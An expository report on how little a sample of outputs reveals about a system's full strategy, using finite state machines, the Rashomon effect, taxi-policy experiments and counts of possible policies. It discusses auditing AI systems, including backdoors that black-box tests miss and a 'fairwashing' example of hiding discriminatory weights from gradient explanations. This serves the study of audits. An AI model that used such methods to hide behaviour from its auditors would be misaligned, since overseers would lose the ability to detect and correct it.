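# How far a small sample of outputs can reveal a system's overall strategy

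## What a strategy is and why a sample of outputs leaves it open

In decision theory and machine learning, a strategy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every situation a system can meet. Machine-learning researchers usually call it a policy, and the two words mean the same thing here. An outside observer sees only outputs, each produced by the rule in one situation, and has to infer from those few cases how the system would act in all the others. The problem arises with electronic circuits, chess programs and trained neural networks, and is easiest to see in a very small machine.

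MIT OpenCourseWare's *Finite State Machines* (2017), the notes to an undergraduate course on how computers work, describes a student who gets a device with a light and two buttons, marked 0 and 1, and has to draw a diagram of the machine inside. The student presses the buttons for an hour in various orders. Button 0 turns the light off if it was on, button 1 turns it on if it was off, and otherwise nothing seems to happen. The obvious diagram has two states, on and off. The notes then diagram another machine, which does the same thing unless somebody presses 1 four times in a row. If the student never did that, the hour's record fits both machines equally well.

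An hour of truly random pressing would almost certainly expose this particular machine, because four 1s in a row turn up after 30 presses on average when both buttons are equally likely. A run of *n* takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 presses on average, which is about 2.1 million for a run of twenty (24 days at one press a second) and about 70,000 years of pressing for a run of forty. The example uses four only to keep things simple. The student's record will always fit another machine too, one that departs from the usual pattern only after a run longer than any in the record.

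### The basic terms

An *action* is what the system does at one step, here turning or keeping the light on or off. A *state* is a description of the situation that contains everything the strategy can respond to; MIT OpenCourseWare describes it as capturing "the relevant history of the input sequence". For the simple light, the relevant history is just the last button pressed. Suppose the fourth 1 in a row switches the other machine's light off and restarts the count. Its state must then include the number of 1s since the last 0 or restart, so this machine needs four states, while the simple light needs two. An observer who assumes that only the last button matters has ruled this machine out before pressing anything.

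A strategy π gives the probability π(*a* | *s*) of taking action *a* in state *s*. If the system never acts at random, π(*s*) is the action it takes in *s*.

The *horizon* is the number of steps in one run of a task. If somebody resets the light after every three presses, the horizon is three and the two machines never differ. At a horizon of four, they differ on one of the sixteen possible sequences of presses. A *query* is one input and the output it produces. Because the light has memory, the input is the whole sequence of presses since the last reset.

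The *compatible set* contains all the strategies in some stated class that agree with every output so far. If the class is Π and the record consists of states *s*₁ to *s*ₙ with the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the compatible set is {π ∈ Π : π(*s*ᵢ) = *a*ᵢ for every *i*}. Learning theorists call it the version space. (Strategies that act at random need a looser test, since a record can make one of them very improbable without contradicting it.)

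What a sample rules out depends on the stated class of machines. The student's hour of pressing leaves only the simple light among machines with at most two states, but it leaves infinitely many machines if the number of states is unlimited. MIT OpenCourseWare concludes that without a limit, the student can never be sure of having seen everything the machine does. With a known limit and a reset button, the student could be sure after enough tests, and how many are needed depends on the theory of machines with memory.

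### Watching, asking and looking inside

The number of strategies that remain also depends on how the observer got the evidence. A *passive sample* consists of outputs on inputs that the observer did not choose, for example a log of the light's use in an ordinary household. People press 1 when the room is dark and 0 when they leave, so the log never contains two 1s in a row. Ten years of it would still fit a machine that departs from its usual behavior at a second consecutive 1. A longer log helps very little if the same habit produced all of it.

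An observer who can choose a system's inputs can learn more than one who only sees a sample of its outputs. *Adaptive querying* means choosing each input in light of the earlier answers, and *adversarial querying* means doing so to find inputs on which the system departs from its usual or claimed behaviour. Both require only what software testers call black-box access, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines as the ability to design inputs, give them to a system and analyse the outputs. The paper argues that this access still falls well short of what an auditor needs, because an AI system accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it completely by querying. Evaluators therefore rely on rules of thumb about which inputs are relevant, which makes their tests unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test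 sets miss, such as backdoors (hidden responses to a particular input).

White-box access adds the system's internal computation. For a neural network, Casper and colleagues include its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (the values it computes on a given input), its gradients (how its output would change with small changes to the input or weights) and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access gives only some of this. They also distinguish outside-the-box access, to such things as training data, source code and documentation. An observer can use this evidence about how developers made the system to argue that some candidate strategies are more plausible than others.

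White-box access to the light means opening its case. A machine with *k* bits of memory has at most 2ᵏ states, so an observer who finds only one bit inside knows the machine has at most two states and can rule out the four-press machine without pressing a button. Finding two bits would prove much less, because the simple light might contain an unused bit. A network with billions of weights seldom has a feature that is as easy to count and as informative. Queries cannot cover all the inputs, but it does not follow that internal access would reveal what they miss.

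### The Rashomon effect

Statisticians ran into a related difficulty when they tried to learn from data how nature connects causes and outcomes. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) used the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different equations, within one class, that have about the same minimum error rate. He took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950). As Breiman retells it, four people witness an incident involving a death and an alleged rape, and in court they report the same facts but tell very different stories of what happened.

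The simplest case is a linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of other variables. Suppose an analyst has 30 candidate variables and wants the best equation with five of them. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five. Analysts usually choose the equation with the lowest error, but many others generally have an error within one per cent of it. Breiman writes out three possible equations of this kind. Only one of their fourteen variables appears in more than one equation, so which variables seem important depends on which equation the analyst chooses.

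Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on test data, and each gave a different picture of how inputs and outputs were related. Rudin (2025) writes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that statisticians who try to model the process behind their data would therefore be unable to determine which model generated it.

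In machine learning, the name now also refers to a field of research. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) found 80 papers with the subject as a central theme. Ganesh and colleagues use "Rashomon set" for the models that pass a developer's selection criteria and are therefore likely candidates for use, though exact definitions vary, which matters when measuring such sets. About a third of the papers deal with good models that make conflicting predictions. *Systemizing Multiplicity* traces the effect to information lost in two places. Any process that turns the world into data simplifies it, and developers then see only a finite sample of what that process could produce. Better data can recover some of the information lost through sampling, but none of what the simplification removed.

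A Rashomon set in this sense is looser than a compatible set, whose members must all match every recorded output. Two models in a Rashomon set can each get 95 cases out of 100 right but fail on different cases, and so disagree on as many as ten. Breiman's results therefore make it plausible, but do not show, that many strategies fit a given record exactly.

### Missing evidence and impossible evidence

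Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination: the evidence available at a given time may not be enough to settle what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* begins with a shopper who has spent ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two. The shopper cannot have bought six oranges, but may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Looking in the bag would settle the question. In other cases no possible observation would help. Newton's mechanics makes exactly the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so nothing observed from inside the universe can favour either assumption. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin objected that new instruments keep changing what people can observe, so two theories that fit the evidence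 equally well today may not do so later. Their objection also applies to the light, because whether evidence could ever decide between two circuits depends on what kind of access the observer has. The long run of 1s that nobody has tried is missing evidence that anyone with the buttons could collect. If two different circuits light up on exactly the same sequences, pressing the buttons will never distinguish them, but someone with a screwdriver can.

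### Actions, computation and goals

People who ask what strategy a system follows may want to know what it would do in situations nobody has observed, which computation produces its actions, or what goal those actions serve. People often treat these as the same question, but answering one can leave the others open.

The same MIT notes describe an electronic lock that opens when the last four inputs are 0-1-1-0. One version tracks how much of the code has just been entered, which takes five states. Another stores the last four inputs and compares them with the code. Given suitable starting contents, the two versions open on exactly the same sequences, so someone who knew exactly when the lock opens would still not know which computation it used.

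Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) produced this situation with neural networks in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. They computed an optimal policy for a task and trained several networks to imitate it, each starting from different random weights. They then used a model checker, a program that can examine every state a policy reaches and every transition between those states, to find networks that behaved identically in the task. Some of these networks still differed in which input features most influenced their choices. This sense of the Rashomon effect is stricter than Breiman's because it requires the networks to take the same actions, not just score equally well.

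When Gross and colleagues changed the environment, however, a combination of such networks could be more robust than a single one. Combining networks would gain nothing if they all chose the same action in every state, so some of these networks must have differed in their actions under the new conditions. Networks that compute their actions differently can therefore act the same in one setting and differently in another.

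Knowing a system's goal is not enough to predict its actions either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to make a good outcome as likely as possible. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. In the patients on record, treatment 1 works for three in five and treatment 0 for two in five, and the system has learned these effects exactly. It must now treat patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. The system could have either of two internal models of the illness, both of which reproduce the record perfectly. Under the first model's equations, treatment 1 works for four in five of the new patients and treatment 0 for one in five. Under the second model's equations, treatment 1 works for two in five and treatment 0 for four in five. A system with the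 first model would therefore keep using treatment 1, while a system with the second would switch to treatment 0.

The observer in this example knows the system's goal in full and knows that the system always picks the option its model rates best. Few observers know this much, and this one still cannot predict the choice. Decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning study the opposite inference, from actions to goals. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the rewards that would explain a system's behaviour. From here on, this report considers what a system would do and how it computes what to do, and leaves the inference of goals to those fields.

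The set of strategies compatible with a sample can grow quickly with the task. Each further press doubles the number of sequences that a strategy for the light has to cover, and the number of possible strategies grows much faster than the number of sequences. Questioning may shrink the compatible set only slowly. For example, there are 1,048,576 machines that act like the simple light except after one particular sequence of twenty presses from a reset, with a different sequence for each machine. A test of twenty presses can expose only one of them.

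## Deciding what counts as the same strategy

Whether those 1,048,576 machines follow different strategies depends on what "the same strategy" means. An observer who cares only about a household that resets the light after every ten presses can count them as one strategy, but an observer who wants to know what would happen without the resets has to count each machine separately. Both counts are correct, but neither can be interpreted without its definition.

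An audit needs a definition for the same reason. In *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) ask an auditor to estimate, to within a stated error, how often a policy takes each action in each state. They acknowledge that these frequencies carry no information about states the policy cannot reach, so an auditor could fully meet their standard without knowing what the policy would do in those states.

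### Six definitions, from strictest to loosest

Suppose a taxi starts at the depot, takes either the north road or the south road, and stops at the station. On either road, its headlights can be on or off, which doesn't affect where it goes. The taxi has two options in three of its four states, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies that involve no chance and no memory. How many of these count as different depends on how we define "the same strategy".

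| Two strategies are the same if they have the same... | Different strategies among the eight |
|---|---|
| parameters | depends on how somebody builds them |
| internal algorithm | depends on how somebody builds them |
| action in every state | 8 |
| action in every state they reach | 4 |
| occupancy measure | 4 |
| score, if the only reward is for reaching the station | 1 |

Two neural networks have the same parameters if all their corresponding weights are equal. This condition is easy to check but usually too strict, since swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the list of weights but leaves every output unchanged.

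It is much harder to define when two algorithms are the same. One version of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder. Another reaches the same remainder by repeatedly subtracting the smaller number from the larger. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise definition captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". People can reasonably disagree about cases like Euclid's, and the answer can depend on what they want the algorithm for.

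*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) addresses this problem in neural networks. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four procedures sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva made 100 networks for each procedure, all at least 96 per cent accurate, and scored pairs of procedures from 0 to 1 by how similar the networks' internal values were. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. An observer could count six algorithms or two, so Sun and Toneva define sameness relative to a chosen level of abstraction.

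If two systems count as having the same strategy whenever they take the same action in every state, an observer can ignore how they compute those actions. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* notes that no procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function, so no mechanical check of this standard works for all programs. With a finite list of states, the observer can in principle check them all. The verdict can depend on which states are listed, since "every state" might mean every state in the present task or in any task the system could face.

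Now take two of the eight taxis. Both go north with their headlights on, but on the south road one would keep its headlights on and the other would switch them off. Their strategies are therefore different if every state counts. If only the states they reach count, the two strategies are the same, because neither taxi ever takes the south road.

### Induced chains, bisimulation and occupancy

The *induced Markov chain* gives a precise definition of "the states they reach". A Markov chain is a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other state. Suppose action *a* moves the environment from state *s* to state *s*′ with probability P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). A strategy that always takes action π(*s*) in state *s* then moves from *s* to *s*′ with probability P(*s*′ | *s*, π(*s*)). A program builds the chain by starting at the initial state and following only the moves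 possible under the strategy. Both taxis have the same chain, which goes from the depot to the north road to the station.

The chain can have far fewer states than the task. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) built one for a trained taxi policy with COOL-MC, a tool that combines reinforcement learning with model checking. Their model of the task had 8,576 states, and the policy reached 252 of them. Another policy could have the same chain and act differently in any of the other 97 per cent of states.

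The chain contains states and probabilities but no actions, so it also treats a taxi that drives north with its headlights on as the same as one that drives north with them off. To distinguish actions that have the same effect on the next state, an observer has to label each state with the action taken there.

*Bisimulation* compares behaviour without relying on the names of states. Two states are bisimilar if they look the same to the observer and have the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. According to *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the idea came from the theory of concurrent programs around 1980. If the observer can see the headlights but cannot tell the two roads apart, a taxi that goes north with its headlights on is bisimilar to one that goes south with its headlights on, although their chains contain different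 states. Testing whether the starting points of two induced chains are bisimilar therefore shows whether the strategies have the same *observable* behaviour in the states they reach. The test requires exact equality, so a probability of 0.500 does not match one of 0.501. For this reason, *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance.

The *occupancy measure* is the share of time a strategy spends in each pair of state and action. Its usual formula is

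d(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(*s*ₜ = *s*, *a*ₜ = *a*),

where *t* counts steps from zero and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. If a strategy has no memory, and the starting point and environment stay the same, dividing d(*s*, *a*) by the total for state *s* gives back the probability of action *a* in that state. This works only for states the strategy reaches. For the eight taxis, comparing occupancy measures therefore gives the same four groups as comparing actions in those states.

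The two definitions can give different answers when strategies have memory. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that, under mild conditions, any strategy with memory has the same occupancy measure as some strategy without it. Their example has one state and two actions, continue and stop. Suppose one strategy continues three times and then stops, so every run lasts four steps. Another has no memory and stops with probability one in four at every step. Both average three continues and one stop per run, so without discounting (γ = 1) they spend the same share of time on each action. But the memoryless strategy stops immediately in a quarter of its runs and continues for more than ten steps in about 6 per cent. An observer who included the number of steps so far in the state would see the difference.

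Laroche and colleagues also show that a strategy's expected total reward depends only on its occupancy measure. Two strategies with the same occupancy measure therefore get the same score, provided the score adds up rewards for single steps (a bonus for runs of exactly four steps would break this rule). But strategies with the same score can still differ greatly. All eight taxis score the same because they all reach the station, so a Rashomon set based on performance could contain every one of them.

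### One hundred copies of a taxi policy

Gross and colleagues judged whether networks had the same strategy by comparing the chains they induced. In their task, a taxi has to carry passengers to their destinations without running out of fuel. The first job is always the same, and later passengers appear at random at one of four places. At each step a network receives ten numbers, including the taxi's position, its fuel, the number of jobs completed and a flag called "done", and picks one of six actions. The researchers trained 100 networks, each with its own random seed, to imitate the optimal policy's action in every state of the five-job model. That policy was certain to complete all five jobs.

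A model checker computed each chain exactly. Watching the taxis drive would not have shown for certain which policies behaved identically, because a policy can succeed or fail on a single run by luck. The 100 policies fell into 10 classes. All 82 policies in the largest class were certain to complete five jobs, while those in the other classes sometimes or always failed.

Within the class of 82, Gross and colleagues ranked the ten inputs by how strongly each affected a network's output, and the rankings differed. They list 21 policies that each shared a ranking with at least one other, and these 21 have nine distinct rankings. The nine differ only modestly, since all of them put the "done" flag first, fuel and the two position coordinates next in some order, and the passenger-on-board flag fifth.

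The researchers then gave five policies with identical chains but different rankings a longer task. The table gives the probability of completing every job.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs | 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
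| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the five | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.423 | 0.046 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permissive policy, best case | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A majority vote among the five did better than a policy picked at random for six and seven jobs, but slightly worse for eight. The permissive policy allows any action that at least one of the five would take. Its perfect record depends on choosing the best allowed action every time, and the model checker found those choices by searching the longer task. The permissive policy also allows always copying policy 1, so its worst case is zero from seven jobs on. A good action was always available among the five suggestions, but a taxi would still need some way to pick it. The practical gain is that the model checker had to search 6,209 states instead of the full model's 72,064.

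The results of Gross and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the policies' internal differences show up as different behaviour when the task changes. If the longer task changes only when a run ends, the taxi passes through the same states as before until it completes the fifth job, so all five policies must act alike up to that point. They can diverge only when the taxi keeps working after five jobs. This never happens in the five-job task, so the training data did not determine what a network should do then. Each policy has a different row in the table, so the five policies already contained at least five different rules for states that nobody had compared. Whether they count as one strategy or five depends on whether the comparison includes longer tasks.

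None of this shows that the differences in ranking caused the divergence. A different random seed changes all of a network's weights, which could alter both the ranking and the actions in new states without either affecting the other. A fairer test would check whether pairs of policies with different rankings diverge more often on six jobs than pairs with the same ranking. Gross and colleagues had suitable pairs among their 21 policies but report no such comparison.

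### Whether feature rankings measure structure

The rankings come from *saliency*, which in its simplest form is the size of the gradient, |∂π/∂*f*|, or how fast the network's output changes as input *f* changes slightly. Averaging over many states gives each input one number. These plain gradients depend on the network's weights. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes tests in which randomising the weights greatly changed plain gradient maps but hardly changed those from another method, guided backpropagation. Passing that test is a minimum requirement, and gradients have a more serious weakness here.

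Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) show in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that two classifiers can agree on all the data yet have almost completely different gradients. In their example, a bank scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income, so the discrimination is visible in the gradient. The bank then adds taxes paid as an input. Everyone pays 40 per cent of income in tax, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add a thousand times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights are now 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1,000 on taxes, so gender looks irrelevant.

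Nobody manipulated the taxi networks, but two of them could also choose the same action in every state and have very different gradients between states. Fuel and position come in whole numbers, so the networks never have to act on the small changes that a gradient describes. The "done" flag may be an extreme case. If it has the same value whenever the taxi has a decision to make, as its name suggests, it cannot explain why the taxi acts differently in different states, yet it came first in all 21 rankings. Rankings are therefore weak evidence for or against two networks using the same algorithm, although different rankings do prove that the networks differ as mathematical functions.

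Changing an input and watching what the policy does is a more direct test. Gross (2026) used *COOL-MC* to compare this test with gradients on a policy that maintains three simulated bridges. The condition of bridge 1 had a larger average gradient (2.09) than the conditions of the other two (1.28 and 0.88). But when Gross replaced its ten-point rating with three coarse levels, the probability that a bridge would fail within 20 years only fell from 0.03547 to 0.03542. The policy's performance did not depend on the exact rating, though it may well have depended on whether the bridge was in good, fair or poor condition. When Gross gave the policy false dates, so that it always acted as if it were in the last four years, the probability of failure rose to 0.07535. The date also had the largest gradient, so the two methods agreed that it was important.

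Interventions like giving a policy a false date may put the policy in a combination of circumstances it would never otherwise meet. This complicates the test, which then partly measures the policy's rule for states it would not otherwise reach. That can be an advantage, since it might separate policies whose induced chains are identical.

### Choosing a definition for a purpose

Someone who wants to predict a system in a deployment that will not change needs to know only what it does in the states it reaches there. If long-run averages are enough, such as how much fuel a fleet of taxis will use, the occupancy measure is sufficient. Questions about single runs require more information, because two strategies with the same averages can differ in how often a run lasts more than ten steps. Two strategies with equal scores can be treated as the same only when the score includes everything the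 person cares about.

Predicting behavior in a changed deployment requires agreement in every state that the new conditions could produce, so the observer has to say which changes are in scope. Agreement on five jobs, for example, did not support a prediction about seven. Covering every state that occurs now is not enough either, as *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) shows with an unknown system that is one of two machines. Both machines answer "wait" with a random signal, left or right. One stores its first signal and repeats it whenever somebody chooses "run", while the other always answers at random. A user who only waits will put the storing machine into each of its memory states about half the time, but will never be able to tell which machine it is. For any two fully specified candidates of this kind, the paper gives an algorithm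 that either proves that the present way of choosing inputs can never separate them or finds a state and an action that would. If users might start choosing "run", the observer has to count the two machines as different now, even though waiting cannot separate them.

Someone who wants to explain how a system works needs "the same strategy" to mean the same algorithm, and has to state at what level of detail. Identical behaviour doesn't show that two systems share an algorithm. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation of one network may not hold for another that performs equally well. An engineer who plans to train a network further may need the strictest definition, which requires the same weights, because networks with different weights can give the same outputs today but respond differently to the same new training data.

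## Counting the strategies that fit, as horizon and number of states grow

An observer can count the strategies that fit a record once they have decided when two strategies are the same. Suppose two strategies are the same only if they prescribe the same action in every state. The easiest strategies to count are deterministic and depend only on the current state.

With A actions and S states, such a strategy is a list with one action for each state. Each entry can be any of the A actions, so there are A^S possible lists. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) gives the same count for what it calls stationary policies. An observer who has seen the system act in k distinct states knows k entries of the list. Each of the other S − k entries could still be any action, so the compatible set has A^(S−k) members.

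A system that receives ten yes-or-no features and picks one of four actions has 2^10 = 1,024 states and 4^1024 = 2^2048 possible strategies, a number with 617 digits. Observing a run through 50 distinct states leaves 4^974 = 2^1948 strategies that fit. This eliminates all but about one strategy in 10^30, but it doesn't help predict what the system does in any other state, because exactly a quarter of the remaining strategies take each of the four actions there.

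Adding one more yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states to 2,048, which doubles the exponent and gives 2^4096 strategies. Only 2^2048 of these ignore the new feature. An observer who is sure that the system ignores it can use the smaller count, but the 50-state run can establish this only for pairs of states it includes that differ in no other feature.

### Rules that depend on time or history

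A strategy may also depend on how many steps have passed. The list then needs an entry for every combination of state and step, so a horizon of H steps gives A^(S·H) strategies. Li and colleagues use a two-state example to show why a system might use such a strategy. In the first state, staying earns 1/H per step, while leaving earns 1 at once and nothing afterwards. With ten steps, the best plan is to stay for nine and leave on the last, which earns 1.9. A deterministic strategy that ignores the time earns only 1, because it either leaves immediately or never leaves. There are four strategies that ignore the time, but 2^20 = 1,048,576 that can depend on it. A single run shows ten of the twenty entries in a strategy of the second kind.

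The count grows much faster if a strategy can respond to everything the system has observed so far. Suppose the system receives one of O possible observations before each action. It could have seen O different sequences by its first action, O² by its second and O^H by its last. The number of decision points is therefore

D = O + O² + … + O^H = O(O^H − 1)/(O − 1),

and there are A^D strategies. Two observations, two actions and ten steps give 2,046 decision points and 2^2046 strategies. One run shows ten of those decision points, so 2^2036 strategies still fit. An eleventh step would add 2,048 decision points, more than the first ten steps had between them.

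Some authors let the system act once before it observes anything, which gives (O^H − 1)/(O − 1) decision points, or 1,023 in the same example. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, draw all such policies for two steps, two actions and two observations. Each policy consists of a first action and a response to each observation, so there are 2^3 = 8. A policy one step longer consists of a first action and a shorter policy for each observation, so if there are Q policies of one length, there are A × Q^O of the next. Starting from two one-step policies, this gives 8, 128, 32,768 and 2,147,483,648 policies for two, three, four and five steps. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, call this growth doubly exponential in the horizon, because the exponent grows exponentially.

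A system could remember its own actions as well as its observations. In the ten-step example with 1,023 decision points, a list covering every history of actions and observations would have 349,525 entries. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that a deterministic system does not need most of them. Its observations already determine its actions, so the extra entries describe histories that could never happen, such as having taken action 2 where it always takes action 1. The list cannot be shortened this way if the system acts at random, or if somebody can overrule its actions or give it a false record of them, because the omitted histories could then occur.

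### Counting in bits

Numbers with hundreds of digits are hard to compare, so the base-2 logarithm of the count, measured in bits, is more useful. A set of 2^b strategies has b bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out one strategy if each answer halves the set. The ten-feature system starts with 2,048 bits. Each new state the observer sees removes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the run through 50 states removes 100 and leaves 1,948. The run eliminates all but one candidate in 10^30, but the share of bits removed, less than 5 per cent, is a better measure of the observer's progress.

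Bits also put a limit on what any single query can achieve. If a query has four possible answers, at least one answer must leave a quarter or more of the candidates, so no query can be sure of removing more than two bits. (Many queries remove far less, and whether better ones exist depends on the candidates.)

Specifying a rule that picks one of A actions in each of S states takes S × log₂ A bits, so the number of bits grows in proportion to the number of states. But d yes-or-no features give 2^d possible states, so the number of bits grows exponentially with the number of features. Twenty features and four actions require 2,097,152 bits. For rules based on the whole history, the number of bits grows exponentially with the horizon.

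A large number of strategies does not make every question about them hard to answer. Li and colleagues prove that a learner can estimate the average total reward of every time-dependent strategy, to a fixed accuracy, from a number of runs that does not grow with the horizon. This is possible because all the strategies act in the same environment, so what the learner finds out about it helps to evaluate every strategy. But when each entry in the list can vary independently, an observer trying to identify a system's strategy cannot use some entries to work out the others.

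### The class matters more than the task

All these counts include every rule that someone could write as a list. Restricting the class of strategies can shrink the count far more than shortening the task. Suppose somebody resets the two-button light after every twenty presses.

| Class of strategies for the light | Size in bits |
|---|---|
| Any response to the latest button | 2 |
| Any machine with at most 4 internal states | at most 20 |
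| Any response to the latest button and the number of presses so far | 40 |
| Any machine with at most 23 internal states | at most about 231 |
| Any program of at most 1,000 bits | fewer than 1,001 |
| Any response to the whole sequence of presses | 2,097,150 |

The figures for machines come from counting diagrams. A machine with n internal states, k possible inputs and m possible outputs has one output for each state, which can be chosen in m^n ways. It also has a next state for each of the nk combinations of state and input, which can be chosen in n^(nk) ways. That gives at most m^n × n^(nk) machines, so specifying one takes at most n log₂ m + nk log₂ n bits. As n grows, the second term becomes much larger than the first, so the number of bits grows about as fast as nk log n. With four states, two buttons and a light that is on or off, there are at most 2^4 × 4^8 = 2^20 machines, or 20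 bits. This limit stays the same however long the run is, while each extra press roughly doubles the number of bits in the last row of the table.

Even a generous limit on states can rule out almost every strategy. A limit of 23 states cuts the total from about two million bits to about 231, yet it keeps all 1,048,576 of the troublesome machines that act like the simple light except after one particular sequence of twenty presses. Each of these machines needs 21 states to track how much of the sequence has occurred, from none to all of it, and two more for ordinary behaviour once a press departs from the sequence.

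The formula gives only an upper limit because many diagrams describe machines that behave identically. *Enumerating regular expressions and their languages* (2012) reports a result by Domaratzki, Kisman and Shallit for one-button machines that accept or reject each sequence of presses. The number of distinct behaviours with n states is about 2^n × (n − 1.38). Ten states give roughly 8,800 behaviours, or 13 bits, while the formula's upper limit is 43 bits.

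Memory limits have a similar effect in games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in that round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kretz, 2011) considers players who remember only their opponent's last three moves. Such a player needs an opening move, two replies for the second round, four for the third and eight for every later round. These 15 choices give 32,768 strategies, few enough for Kretz to play each one against every other. The number of strategies would be the same in a game of 10,000 rounds. If players could respond to the opponent's entire history, specifying one strategy for a game of that length would take about 2^10000 bits.

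The count still grows quickly with memory. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) counts the deterministic strategies that respond to both players' moves in the last m rounds. There are 16 for one round, 65,536 for two and 1.84 × 10^19 for three, which take 4, 16 and 64 bits to specify. Kretz gets 2,097,152 for two rounds by treating strategies that differ only in their opening moves as distinct, while Murase and Baek leave opening moves out. Those moves do not affect long-run averages when both players occasionally make mistakes.

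Strategies with short programs form another restricted class. There are two programs of one bit, four of two bits and so on, so there are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of at most L bits, whatever the task. At most one in 2^1047 of the strategies for the ten-feature system has a program of 1,000 bits or fewer. An observer who could assume a short program would therefore have far fewer candidates, but would have to justify the assumption.

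The same reasoning applies to neural networks. A network with a billion 16-bit weights can follow at most 2^(16 billion) strategies. This limit excludes nothing in a task with ten yes-or-no features and four actions. A task with 34 such features and two actions has about 2^(17.2 billion) possible strategies, so the network could follow only a tiny fraction of them. Even then, identifying its strategy could take up to 16 billion bits of information.

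A simple strategy can also produce a record of actions that has no short description. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) describes an environment that produces observations with no pattern and rewards the system for copying them. The resulting actions have no short description, but the rule "copy the observation" does. An observer who recorded only the actions would see noise, while one who also recorded the observations could find a very simple candidate strategy.

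### Strategies with probabilities

There are infinitely many strategies that choose moves at random. For example, a prisoner's dilemma player who remembers one round has four situations to respond to, one for each combination of the two players' last moves. *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity* describes such a player's strategy by four probabilities of cooperating, each strictly between 0 and 1. Most of these strategies are extremely similar to others, so they can be counted to a chosen precision, treating probabilities as close as 0.500 and 0.501 as the same.

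The observer first chooses a distance between strategies and a radius r. The *covering number* is then the smallest number of reference strategies needed for every strategy in the class to lie within r of at least one of them.

The distance between two of these players is the largest difference in their probability of cooperating in any of the four situations. With a radius r of 0.05, the ten probabilities 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 are enough to cover one situation. Nine would be too few, because each covers a range of only 0.1. Four situations therefore need 10^4 = 10,000 reference strategies, or 13.3 bits, compared with 4 bits for the players who never act at random. A radius of 0.005 raises the number to 100^4, or 26.6 bits. In general, two actions and S states give about S × log₂(1/(2r)) bits, so the number of bits is still proportional to the number of states, and halving the radius adds one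 bit per state.

The choice of distance can matter as much as the radius. Suppose two strategies take different actions in a state occupied 1 per cent of the time, and the difference affects nothing else. They are as far apart as possible if distance is the largest difference in any state, but only 0.01 apart in *total variation* between their occupancy measures, which is the share of time that would have to move from one pair of state and action to another to make the measures match. With a radius of 0.05 in total variation, one reference strategy could cover both. An observer looking for rare departures from normal behaviour could therefore report a small covering number and miss those departures.

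Shihab and colleagues use covering numbers of this second kind to measure how many different near-optimal policies a task has. Their *Rashomon capacity* is the base-2 logarithm of the covering number for those policies' occupancy measures. The radius is 1/H, where H = 1/(1 − γ) measures how far ahead rewards still carry much weight, so the count becomes finer as the horizon grows. They always compute the capacity for a stated class of policies, which one of their examples shows is necessary.

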